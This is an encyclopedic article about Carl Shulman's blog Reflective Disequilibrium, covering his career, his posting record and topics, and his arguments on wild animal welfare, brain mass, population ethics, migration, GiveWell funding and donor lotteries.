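# Carl Shulman's blog Reflective Disequilibrium: its history, aims and readers

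## What the blog is, who writes it and when it posted

*Reflective Disequilibrium* is the personal blog of Carl Shulman, a Canadian-American researcher best known for his work on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. He published the first post on Google's Blogspot service on 24 March 2012 and the latest there on 15 October 2020. In between, he wrote about fifty posts on charity, migration, animals, moral philosophy, global catastrophes and the settlement of space. The name is a play on "reflective equilibrium", the philosophers' term for when a person's moral judgments about cases and their general principles fit together.

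Shulman wrote for people who shared much of his background in effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money or a career. The rationalist community, which overlaps with it, consists of the readers and writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, who care about clear reasoning and were early to worry about AI. Many people in both are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. When Shulman started his own blog in 2012, he had been posting on Overcoming Bias since December 2006 and on LessWrong since March 2009. Seven months later he became the fourth regular author at Overcoming Bias. Its founder, the economist Robin Hanson, announced this in *Welcome Carl Shulman* (2012), adding that the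 two had often disagreed.

*Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) is a fairly typical post. It opens with a one-paragraph summary and runs to 731 words under plain headings. It addresses two problems with giving small sums. Nobody can justify a thousand hours of research into where to give $1,000, and some projects, such as a new organisation or staff position, need a minimum sum to start. Shulman proposes a gamble. A donor who believes that *n* times the money would do more than *n* times the good should prefer a 1/*n* chance of directing *n* dollars to the certainty of directing one. Suppose B has $1,000 but her favourite project needs $100,000, while A is giving $500,000 to a large charity anyway. B gives her $1,000 to A's charity, and in return A gives $100,000 to B's project with probability 1/100. The expected sum on each side is $1,000.

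Few small donors will arrange such a bet themselves, so the post ends with instructions for a nonprofit that might do it for them. The nonprofit collects donations through the year in a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend grants to charities. At the end of the year it uses a public source of randomness to draw a winner, with odds proportional to each person's donation, and invites the winner to recommend a charity for the whole pool. Effective altruists now call this a donor lottery.

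### Shulman's career

Shulman was born around 1982, earned a philosophy degree at Harvard and attended New York University School of Law, according to his biography on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. He worked at the law firm Reed Smith and at Clarium Capital, a hedge fund, before he turned to research.

The dates of his first research job are the least certain. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to an undated biography on the futurist site World Transformed, he studied the consequences of different routes to machine intelligence there, and used existing data, such as evolutionary history, to estimate how feasible each route is. The Alignment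 Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, lists three of his papers, including one from 2010 that puts a high probability on human-level AI before 2060. Early versions of his entry on the LessWrong wiki place him at the Singularity Institute, and a later editor changed the name to MIRI. He may therefore still have been a fellow in 2013, though the editor may only have been updating the institute's name. By December 2016 Shulman himself counted MIRI among his former employers.

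80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, lists Shulman as its director of careers research and dates the role to early 2012. He wrote six posts for its blog between November 2011 and February 2012, on topics including salary rankings, start-ups and the odds of becoming prime minister of the United Kingdom. *Reflective Disequilibrium* began four weeks after the last of these, which was published on 25 February 2012. Its first post asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient, which has little to do with careers advice, so the new blog was not an obvious continuation of his earlier posts.

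Shulman was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Ough credits the institute with the concept of existential risk in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, although Bostrom's paper on the subject dates from 2002, before the institute existed. It is unclear when Shulman became an associate. The institute's closing statement lists three papers he co-wrote among its key publications, the earliest from 2013, and by December 2016 he was describing himself as working for it. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Shulman's biography on the EA Forum still lists him as "currently" there, so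 it is not a reliable source for his present work.

That biography also lists him as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a name that is also no longer in use. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025. Shulman was doing "significant consulting" for it by the end of 2016. It is unclear whether he still advises it.

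A grant from March 2018 shows how highly Open Philanthropy rated Shulman's advice. It gave $5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism USA to create a discretionary fund for him to run. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* (2018) explains that Shulman might do more good with his first $5 million than the funder could do with its own last $5 million. He did not have to be the better grantmaker overall, because his best ideas only had to beat the weakest grants Open Philanthropy would otherwise make. It chose him first because he had already advised it extensively. He also took part in a parallel scheme in which outside investigators proposed grants and the staff discussed each one in detail before deciding, whereas the new fund left the decision with him. He had mentioned that he might fund studies of when transformative AI might arrive, better models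 for predicting innovation in drugs and biotechnology, and work on how quantum computing would affect chemistry, computing and nanotechnology. The grant page does not show what he did fund.

### The posting record

The fullest list of his writing is Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, which covers papers, recorded conversations and posts in every venue from 2006 onwards. Rice lists 45 posts on *Reflective Disequilibrium* up to November 2019, and the blog has at least five more from 2020, for a total of at least 50. The table below groups them by topic, based on their titles, and a few could fit in other groups. For example, a post on how immigration could make the Against Malaria Foundation more cost-effective is under migration, and one on spreading happiness to the stars is under the long-run future, which here includes global catastrophes.

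| Year | Giving and poverty | Migration | Animals | Ethics | Long-run future | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 2013 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2014 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
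| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **All** | **16** | **7** | **6** | **6** | **14** | **1** | **50** |

Giving is the blog's largest subject, but every post on it dates from between December 2013 and August 2016. Every post on migration dates from between July 2013 and September 2014, so in 2014 the blog would have seemed to be about charity and open borders. In the first year Shulman wrote mostly about ethics and the far future: how to discount later benefits, what to eat after an asteroid impact, and whether a nuclear winter could kill everyone. Eight of the nine posts since October 2018 concern the long-run future, with subjects including space colonies, solar power and pandemics. The ninth is on population ethics, and its argument depends on how many people might live in that future. The only post that fits none of these subjects, from May 2014, is about the risk of fraud in research.

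Shulman posted in bursts. He published four posts on consecutive days in May 2012 and eight in January 2014, almost half of that year's total. He published three more in the first five days of November 2015, three within four days of October 2018, and three within nine days of May 2020. He posted nothing for six months from December 2012, fourteen months from September 2014, twenty-six months from August 2016 and thirteen months from October 2018.

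Shulman sometimes kept writing elsewhere while the blog was quiet. In the last quarter of 2016 he published three pieces on the EA Forum, one of which, at 5,886 words, was longer than anything on his own site. Rice then records nothing by him in any venue from 1 January 2017 until 17 October 2018. The $5 million grant fell within this period. Advising and grantmaking may have left him too little time for the blog, but Shulman's own explanation is missing.

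The posts also changed in length. Rice counted about 72,000 words in 44 of them, including quotations, footnotes and tables. Half have fewer than 1,150 words, and the shortest, on whether some future obstacle dooms civilisations like ours, has 299. Up to March 2014 the posts averaged a little under 1,100 words. Between May and September of that year, Shulman published seven that average 3,800 words and make up more than a third of the total words. Four of these are about migration, including the longest on the blog, a study of Singapore's levies on foreign workers, at 4,996 words. The fourteen-month gap came directly after these posts. Shulman returned in November 2015 with two more long posts, on farmed animals, but did not keep writing at that length.

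Shulman seems to have published only a small part of what he drafted. Rice quotes a remark that Shulman keeps "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts" to which he adds ideas, citations and links. The remark comes from a document of research advice that Claire Zabel published with him in June 2016, when *Reflective Disequilibrium* had 40 posts. By that description, the folder holds notes as well as unfinished essays, and they may not all have been meant for this blog. It still makes the gaps between posts easier to understand, because someone who files his notes as drafts can finish several in a week when he has time and then none for a year.

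### Since October 2020

The last two posts on the Blogspot site are dated 15 October 2020, and both are about biological catastrophe. Shulman's public work since then has taken other forms. TYPE III AUDIO's *Carl Shulman*, a catalogue of recordings, includes a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2021 about the case for work on existential risk, and two on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 about AI. It also has readings of three texts he wrote with others: two from 2022, one with Bostrom on the moral and political standing of digital minds and one on whether advanced AI could fix a society's values in place for very long periods, and a third from 2023 on how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes.

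The one sign that he has revived the name is an entry in the public directory of sites kept by Ghost, which makes software for blogs and newsletters. In June 2026 the directory listed a *Reflective Disequilibrium* under Technology, with Carl Shulman as its creator and a tagline about "the future of technology, society, and how to make things go better". The entry gives no web address, start date or posts. The site may be a new home for the old archive, a new blog under the old title, or something Shulman set up and has not used.

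## The title and the way the posts argue

Shulman does not appear to have publicly explained why he called the blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*. The name plays on "reflective equilibrium", a term the American philosopher John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. People using Rawls's method start from their considered judgments, the moral opinions they form when they are reasonably well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that account for those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

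Someone might believe that a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, but also that people should always do whatever saves the most lives. To resolve the conflict, she can drop the principle, add an exception for killing, or decide that the surgeon should operate. In a narrow equilibrium, she only makes her initial opinions consistent. In a wide one, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics, and she may give up any of her initial opinions.

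Rawls described reflective equilibrium as "not necessarily stable", since further cases may lead people to revise their judgments again (quoted in Mikhail 2011, *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*). Philosophers usually use the term for a temporary agreement among a person's moral opinions, according to a LessWrong comment of January 2013, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*. Many LessWrong users, including the site's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, instead meant the stable state someone would reach after considering every possible moral argument. The comment adds that a person might have several such end states, depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or none at all.

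"Disequilibrium" could therefore mean that some new case has upset the balance, or that nobody has reached the final one. Both meanings seem to fit several posts in which Shulman finds conflicts between people's beliefs and leaves them to decide which beliefs to give up. This reading is an inference, and the title may be just a pun. The reading also fits only part of the blog. The donor lottery post, for example, solves a practical problem without questioning anyone's principles.

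### Vegan advocacy and wild animals

The reading best fits Shulman's *Vegan advocacy and pessimism about wild animal welfare* (30 July 2013). He had met animal advocates who thought that wild animals' lives are on balance so bad that suffering in the wild far exceeds suffering on farms. The same advocates thought that persuading people to become vegan was the most cost-effective charity available, because it soon helps farm animals. Shulman claims that raising livestock shrinks wild animal populations. If that is true, each new vegan leaves more animals alive in the wild, which these advocates should regard as a harm.

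The factual claim came from Gaverick Matheny, who had used it for the opposite purpose. He was attacking the "logic of the larder", the old argument that eating animals does them a favour, since fewer would exist without the demand for meat. He answered that most farm animals have lives not worth living, and that livestock displace a larger number of wild animals. Shulman supports the second point with figures for plant growth. Cropland produces about 650 grams of carbon per square metre per year, compared with 1,250 for temperate forest and 2,000 for tropical rainforest, and people and their livestock take much of what grows on it. Matheny counted the loss of wild animals as a harm done by eating meat because he assumed their lives are worth living, but someone who thinks their lives are bad has to count it as a benefit.

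The argument that veganism does harm depends on how much a change in land use changes wild populations, not just on the totals. Suppose all the suffering in the wild is 1,000 times all the suffering on farms. If ending livestock farming increased wild suffering by 1%, it would add ten times as much suffering as it removed. If the increase were 0.05%, it would add only half as much, and veganism would still reduce suffering overall. The data on how land use affects wild populations are poor. Shulman suggested that advocates pay for research on how many animals live on different kinds of land.

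Shulman wrote "I remain agnostic on the question" of whether wild animals' lives are good or bad overall. Pessimists point out that most wild animals die young. Shulman replied that even short-lived animals spend most of their lives not dying, and that the shortest-lived have the simplest nervous systems, so they may feel little or nothing. He added that if the pessimists are wrong, the loss of wild animals is a serious further harm of eating meat, and advocates should give it more prominence.

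Advocates who remain pessimistic can say that some new vegans will come to care about wild animals and eventually reduce their suffering by more than the diet increased it. Shulman allows this argument, but advocates who rely on it can no longer present vegan outreach as a charity with a proven record, because its value then depends on a guess about how society's attitudes will change. Some activists who worked on vegan advertising told him they would oppose factory farming even if animals ended up worse off overall, because farming is an active harm and suffering in the wild is only a failure to help. That position is consistent, but it means they are no longer choosing charities by how much suffering each prevents.

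Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering who shares the pessimists' view of wild lives, replied in the comments that he had worried about the same problem since 2006. He was less sure of the facts than Shulman. Livestock farming contributes to climate change, which he thought was about equally likely to be good or bad for wild animals. He also thought new American farmland was more likely to replace grassland than forest, and grassland in temperate regions grows about as much plant matter per hectare as crops do. Overall, he thought meat farming was slightly more likely than not to reduce wild populations. He still supported vegan outreach, mainly because he expected it to make people care more about animals in general, and he said that life-years per dollar were the wrong measure of its value.

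Tomasik's points about climate and grassland weaken the factual claim on which the whole argument depends, but his point about attitudes does not, because Shulman had already described what that reply commits people to. When a reader asked two years later whether the conclusion still held, Shulman narrowed it. He said that the data were too poor for much confidence about whether wild populations would rise or fall, and that what little he had learned since then suggested smaller effects. He still argued that, to be consistent, advocates should not rank chickens far above cows because there are more chickens and then leave out wild animals, which are far more numerous than chickens.

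The post led Peter Hurford, head administrator of the utilitarian forum Felicifia, to rate the promotion of veganism lower, "at least a little bit", as he wrote in a thread there started by Arepo (2013), *Shulman's Vegan advocacy & pessimism re wild animal welfare*. He still found it plausible that such campaigns were the best way to make people take other species seriously in the long run. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Logic of the larder* credits Shulman with pointing out the tension, and adds that, partly for such reasons, some advocates in effective altruism prefer measures that don't require people to change their diets, such as more humane slaughter. *How should vegetarians actually live?*, an essay Sittler wrote as an Oxford student, similarly argues that vegetarians who applied their principles consistently would be concerned mostly with wild animals.

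### Counting brains

All these comparisons depend on how much a beetle matters relative to a cow. Shulman doubted that each animal should count equally. In the vegan advocacy post, he used the example of patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, which can then feel and act quite independently. It seemed implausible to him that the cut doubles the amount of experience, so he concluded that parts of a brain can probably have their own experiences even when connected. If a human brain contains a million structures as complex as an insect's brain, it may then produce far more pleasure or pain than an insect's does.

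In September 2013 he published a table that lets readers compare species by total brain mass, as one alternative to counting individuals. He multiplied 2011 livestock populations from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by typical brain masses. The world's 20.7 billion chickens, with brains of 4 grams each, have about 83,000 tonnes of brain in total, compared with 9.6 million tonnes for humans. He later added neuron counts for humans, cows and chickens, based on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel.

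| Animal | Number alive | Brain mass each | Share of combined brain mass | Neurons each | All neurons, relative to humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.11 billion | 1,350 g | 90.23% | 85 billion | 100% |
| Cows | 1.43 billion | 442 g | 5.92% | 3 billion | 0.71% |
| Pigs | 0.97 billion | 180 g | 1.64% | – | – |
| Sheep | 1.09 billion | 140 g | 1.44% | – | – |
| Chickens | 20.71 billion | 4 g | 0.78% | 221 million | 0.76% |

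The two percentage columns have different bases, so the comparisons here are with humans alone. The world's cows have 6.6% as much brain mass as humans but only 0.7% as many neurons, while chickens have 0.9% as much brain mass and 0.8% as many neurons. The gap for cows is larger because their neurons are less tightly packed. On these figures, a gram of cow brain holds about 7 million neurons, compared with 55 million for chickens and 63 million for humans. Cows therefore have more than seven times the total brain mass of chickens but about the same number of neurons. The cow neuron figure is projected from other species, and the chicken figure comes from the red junglefowl, a wild relative.

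None of this shows how much any animal matters morally. When a reader asked Shulman whether he thought the capacity for good and bad experiences was proportional to brain mass, he answered that the post was mainly a reference for people already interested in the question. Other readers pointed out that much of a brain runs the body without any awareness, and that small brains may devote a larger share of their tissue to emotion. The table also leaves out how good or bad the lives are, so even if chickens had under 1% of the relevant experience, they could have a much larger share of the misery. It omits farmed fish, as well as wild invertebrates, which by Shulman's account have the vast majority of the neurons on Earth.

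The choice of formula matters even more. Grilo (2025), in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, assumes that the range between an animal's best and worst possible welfare is its neuron count, as a fraction of a human's, raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, a chicken counts for 0.26% of a human, and Shulman's neuron percentages are unchanged. With an exponent of ½, a chicken counts for about 5%, and the world's chickens together count for about 15% of humanity, roughly four times as much as its cows. With an exponent of 0, every animal counts the same, and chickens outweigh humans almost three to one. Nobody has a good way to measure the exponent, but Grilo extends the calculation to ants, mites and worms in the soil and finds that the exponent affects their comparison with farm animals more than any other factor.

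Shulman's posts usually give a short summary, public data and a rough estimate, which readers often improve on in the comments. The brain-mass post follows this form. In its comments, Tomasik guessed that counting neurons would raise the animals' share, and Shulman replied that it would raise the humans' instead.

A longer exchange under the vegan advocacy post undermined Shulman's claim to another reader that wild animals make up only a small part of all land vertebrates by mass. He had based the claim on a chart in the post by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, which compared the biomass of wild and domestic animals. A reader, Sören, noticed that dividing Smil's total for wild land vertebrates by Tomasik's estimate of their number gave an average dry weight of under half a gram, which seemed impossible. Shulman suspected that Tomasik had relied too much on counts of rainforest amphibians,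 and Tomasik revised his estimate. Tomasik then read Smil's book and concluded that Smil had counted only mammals, so the figures had never been in conflict and the chart did not support Shulman's claim about all land vertebrates.

### People who will exist anyway

In November 2019 Shulman looked for the same kind of conflict in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. He discussed a person-affecting view on which the only effects that count morally are those on people who will exist whatever we choose. He calls these people "necessary" and those whose existence depends on our choice "contingent".

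The view seems to leave little reason to care about the far future. Almost anything we do slightly changes when children are conceived, and a child conceived at a different moment is a different person. One action therefore soon changes the identity of nearly everyone born on Earth. The philosopher Michael Plant concluded that, roughly speaking, the well-being of future beings does not count on this view. He argued for helping long-lived creatures who already exist, such as humans and dogs.

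Shulman grants the moral view but questions the factual assumption that few necessary people will be around in the far future. He gives three ways their number or lifespans could be vast.

Technology might greatly extend the lives of people already alive. Shulman quotes an argument by Bostrom, who thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of them will live to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom imagined that they might then live for billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, while without such life extension the average person would lose about forty years to sudden extinction.

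There may also be civilisations on distant planets. Nothing we do can affect them faster than light can travel, so whoever is alive there when our influence first arrives would have existed whatever we chose. If they live for centuries or longer, signals or settlers from Earth could reach them within their lifetimes. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would then have reason to care what kind of civilisation Earth sends out, even though its future members would count only as a means of helping the aliens.

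The last possibility is fission, in which one person becomes two. Philosophers usually imagine a surgeon transplanting each half of a brain into a different body, but Shulman thinks copying minds onto computers is a more plausible route. If both resulting people count as continuations of the original, both are necessary people, and copying could increase the number of necessary people indefinitely. But some philosophers think the original dies and two new people begin. If they are right, fission makes almost no difference to the argument.

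The weakest premise, which all three cases depend on, is that benefits add up without limit, so that a small chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a large chance of an ordinary one. Shulman had questioned this himself in the comments on the vegan advocacy post, where he pointed out that the value of many lives need not be the sum of the values of each and could instead approach a ceiling. He thought there was "a lot to be said for" such theories. With a low enough ceiling, a 1% chance of a billion years might be worth less than forty certain years. Shulman addressed the 2019 argument mainly to people who do add benefits up, and it works best against them. Someone who holds the person-affecting view because they think morality is about what we owe to particular people could refuse to add benefits up and keep Plant's conclusion.

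Shulman had already made a similar argument about views that judge a population by its average welfare. Under these views, a large future population does not automatically matter more than a small one. He argued that past animals, and perhaps life elsewhere in the universe, form a huge population that nobody can now affect. Suppose it has *M* members with average welfare *a*, and we can bring about *N* future people with average welfare *w*. They change the overall average by *N*(*w* − *a*)/(*M* + *N*). When *M* is much larger than *N*, this is close to *N*(*w* − *a*)/*M*, so doubling the number of future people roughly doubles their effect on the average. In practice, the average view therefore gives large future populations overwhelming weight, much as adding up welfare does.

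### Where moral intuitions come from

These posts show people that they have something to revise, but give them little help deciding what. Shulman said more about how to decide in August 2016, when Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy interviewed him for a study of which beings deserve moral concern. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman* (2016), he suggested asking what produced an intuition, what the same process would have produced in other circumstances, and whether one still trusts the process after seeing the answers.

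In one of his examples, booths pay people to undergo pain and then erase their memory of it and any aversion they learned. He expected people in that world to come to approve of the booths and to develop theories on which unremembered pain does not matter. Convenience may have partly shaped our own intuitions too. People also pick up taboos by imitation, and come to value for their own sake things that were once only useful. A person may still endorse such values after learning where they came from, so Shulman did not conclude that they are mistaken. But he did reject the common intuition that processes in our own brains and bodies have no moral importance if we are not aware of them. The split-brain argument of 2013 had also counted against that intuition.

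When a case is too unusual for people to have settled habits about it, Shulman tries to imagine how they would judge the practice if it were already common. Muehlhauser's more ambitious method was to imagine many copies of himself living different lives, studying the arguments and then advising him on his values. Shulman saw some merit in this but pointed out that nobody can check the answer. He suggested also making checkable predictions, such as what one will think about a moral question in a month or how people will answer a survey about it.

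This is close to wide reflective equilibrium, in which facts about where a judgment came from can count against it. Shulman also saw a limit to the method. If we imagine drastic enough changes to the influences on our moral views, none of our present values survive, and in some cases no values do. People therefore have to decide which changes are reasonable to consider, and they do this "in pursuit of reflective equilibrium", according to the notes. Open Philanthropy wrote the notes, so the phrase may not be Shulman's own.

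## Its readers, and its ties to other blogs and to GiveWell

Many of the blog's first readers probably knew Shulman from Overcoming Bias. He wrote six short guest posts there between December 2006 and November 2008. He returned as a regular author in October 2012, when Hanson wanted more time to write a book, but wrote only five posts in that role, the last in February 2013. He also put three of them on *Reflective Disequilibrium*.

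Readers discussed those three posts almost entirely at Overcoming Bias. By June 2017, according to Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, an interview about nuclear winter had 32 comments there and none on Shulman's own blog. A post on breeding happier livestock had 91 comments there and 4 on his blog, and one on whether some future obstacle dooms civilisations like ours had 45 and none. The 41 posts on his blog by then averaged about five comments, and nine had none. The post on vegan advocacy had the most, with 26.

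The table adds up Rice's figures for each site. Posts that appeared on two sites count in both rows.

| Site | Posts | Comments | Average per post | Most on one post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective Disequilibrium | 41 | 202 | 5 | 26 |
| Overcoming Bias | 11 | 262 | 24 | 91 |
| LessWrong | 7 | 694 | 99 | 299 |
| EA Forum | 5 | 254 | 51 | 182 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Comments are a poor measure of readership, however. Rice's figures include Shulman's own replies and any unremoved spam, and people who find the same text in two places will usually comment where others are already arguing. The subject also affects the number of comments. The EA Forum total comes mostly from a post Shulman wrote with four other people about their concerns with the organisation Intentional Insights.

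The LessWrong post with 299 comments, from June 2013, was about Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. Shulman asked LessWrong users why they tend to take only the closed box when most philosophers take both. He published the post two weeks before he resumed his own blog, and Rice records no later LessWrong posts by him.

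### Felicifia, open borders and the EA Forum

Readers also shared the posts on other sites. Arepo started the Felicifia thread on vegan advocacy the day after Shulman's post appeared, in case other users had missed it. The thread drew two replies, both copied from what the commenters had already written to Shulman elsewhere. In one, Daniel Dorado from Madrid said advocates should oppose discrimination between species in general, because he thought people who accept that idea find it easier to care about wild animals. He added that several charities in Spain and South America already did this, but few in the United States did.

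The seven posts on migration had a more specialised audience, which included people who campaign for freer migration. They contain almost 21,000 words, more than a quarter of the total Rice counted for the blog, but drew only 13 comments, and four of them drew none. Open Borders: The Case, a website that argues for letting people move freely between countries, has a profile of Shulman that lists five of the seven. Shulman's study of Singapore's levies on foreign workers has no comments, but Nathan Smith cited it six days after publication in a post titled *Make More Singapores*. Shulman was friendly with some of the people behind the site and active in the Open Borders Action Group, but he had no formal position.

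Shulman became interested in immigration as a possible cause for donors. In November 2013, he and the philosopher Nick Beckstead listed immigration reform among five causes worth investigating. They argued that many workers in poor countries could produce far more in rich ones. They thought the most plausible objections were that reform might be politically impossible and that migration might have bad political and cultural effects. This may be why Shulman later studied Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which admit very large numbers of foreign workers without offering most of them citizenship.

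His conclusions did not always suit campaigners. In January 2014 he examined estimates that open borders would double the world's economic output. He argued that a doubling is not absurd, since it would only raise average world income to about the level of Greece, or match a couple of decades of ordinary growth. But it would require most people in the developing world to move. After looking at polls and past migration, he judged the estimates too high for the next several decades, though he still expected large gains. In the longer run, population growth in poor countries and better schooling for migrants' children could push the gains beyond a doubling, while economic development in poor countries could reduce them. The website Open Borders: The Case cites this post on its page about the claim.

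Shulman posted a copy of one entry, on the ages of GiveWell's recommended charities, on the EA Forum in December 2015. Other users later added link posts, which point to a text published elsewhere and often reproduce it. The copy of the brain-mass table has 41 points from readers' votes, and a copy of a 2020 post on pandemics has 71. Neither copy has any comments, which is another reason not to infer from the blog's low comment counts that few people read it.

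### GiveWell and funging

Shulman knew GiveWell's staff before he blogged about their work. In August 2013 he took part in a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, about flow-through effects. The transcript is more than twice as long as any post on the blog. Flow-through effects are the indirect and later consequences of a good deed, such as the growth or innovation that follows a saved life. A month later, Alexander Berger and Sean Conley interviewed Shulman for GiveWell about global catastrophic and existential risks.

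His first post on GiveWell's recommendations followed on 3 December. GiveWell had just dropped its previous first choice, the Against Malaria Foundation, because the charity had struggled to arrange enough bed net distributions to spend the money it already had. The new list from GiveWell (2013) consisted of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and two charities that treat parasitic worms. Most GiveWell staff thought cash did less good per dollar than deworming, and less still than nets, but they hoped GiveDirectly's example would change how others gave aid. Shulman replied that GiveDirectly had grown about sixfold in a year, so another dollar would now do less to secure its future.

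Shulman suggested people who followed GiveWell should save their money for a better recommendation, or pay for GiveWell's research. GiveWell had directed about $9.5 million to charities in 2012, and gifts from small donors had more than doubled since. Research that makes the average donation 1% more effective is worth $95,000 a year if GiveWell directs $9.5 million, and $190,000 if it directs twice as much. If the total passed $20 million, he would rather see research spending at 10% of it than at 5%.

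A reader objected that falling returns are a sign of success, since another gram of vitamin C does little once the scurvy is cured. Shulman answered that this would be right if GiveWell already had a correct and stable ranking of charities, but both he and GiveWell expected further research to find better charities. He was right about the bed nets, at least, because GiveWell was recommending the Against Malaria Foundation again by 2016. Karnofsky had not advised small donors to wait, partly because GiveWell learned from the donations it directed and used the totals to attract more donors.

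Nine days later, Shulman took up the possibility that Good Ventures might pay less for GiveWell's research if readers paid for it. Effective altruists call this funging. Suppose a charity needs $100, and a foundation will fill whatever gap remains at the end of the year. If a donor gives $10, the foundation gives $90 instead of $100. The charity still gets $100, so the donor has in effect given $10 to the foundation.

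Shulman thought some donors should be content with that. Good Ventures was investing most of its money until it found better uses for it, so the $10 would be saved for later along with the rest. Donors who planned to wait and then follow GiveWell's advice would get much the same result as by saving the money themselves. Those who expected to disagree with Good Ventures had more reason to use their own donor-advised fund. The research project was GiveWell Labs, which looked for opportunities outside GiveWell's usual areas. GiveWell renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, and it became the funder that Shulman later advised.

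In 2015 GiveWell tried to reassure small donors by recommending that Good Ventures pay a fixed share of each charity's funding gap, however much those donors gave. GiveWell called this "splitting" and said it would avoid funging, in which a donor's gift leads the foundation to give less. Shulman showed in August 2016 that this depends on what happens to the part of the gap that nobody fills. If the charity still needs that money a year later, Good Ventures will pay a share of it then, and will pay less because of the donor's earlier gift.

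Suppose the charity needs $100 in total and the foundation pays half of the remaining gap each year. The table compares what the charity has received with and without a single $10 gift in the first year.

| Time | Without the gift | With the gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $50.00 | $60.00 | $10.00 |
| One year later | $75.00 | $80.00 | $5.00 |
| Two years later | $87.50 | $90.00 | $2.50 |
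| Three years later | $93.75 | $95.00 | $1.25 |

After three years, funging has cancelled seven-eighths of the gift. In Shulman's extreme example, a foundation that paid half of the remaining gap every day in December would alone fill all but 47 cents of a $1 billion gap.

In practice, some needs lapse before anyone pays for them, and a gift that meets one of those needs makes a lasting difference. If a fraction *d* of the unmet need lapses each year and the foundation then pays half of what remains, the lasting value of a gift is 2*d*/(1 + *d*) of its face value. A $100 gift is worth about $18 if 10% lapses each year, $40 if 25% does and $67 if half does. Shulman agreed with a reader named Ryan that early money may help a young charity grow and so increase its later needs, which would weaken funging.

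Shulman was consulting for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project at the time, and said so at the end of the post. He asked GiveWell to address the assurances it had already given donors. GiveWell later added a note to its *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) saying that the approach changed in 2016. Good Ventures now sets its budget for these charities with Open Philanthropy, without tying it to the size of their funding gaps. That removes the yearly recalculation Shulman had criticised, but the note does not mention him, and GiveWell may have had other reasons.

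Critics also asked why a foundation with so much money would leave any of the gap to others. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* gives one possible answer, that the foundation expects even its last dollar to do more good elsewhere, and calls this a bold claim. Shulman was inclined to accept it. He thought Good Ventures had a good chance of doing more by funding science or politics to help the global poor, animals or future generations than by buying more bed nets.

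The sums are now much larger. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). People who give to GiveWell's charities therefore have even more reason to ask what the large funder would have paid without them.

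### From a gamble to the donor lottery

Donor lotteries are the clearest case of people putting one of the blog's ideas into practice. On 4 January 2014 Shulman suggested that small donors who envied large donors' opportunities could use casinos or risky investments to exchange a donation for a small chance of a much larger one. Casinos and tax authorities would take part of the money, and he expected investments to lose the least. In March 2016 he proposed a nonprofit lottery to avoid those losses. Each post drew three comments.

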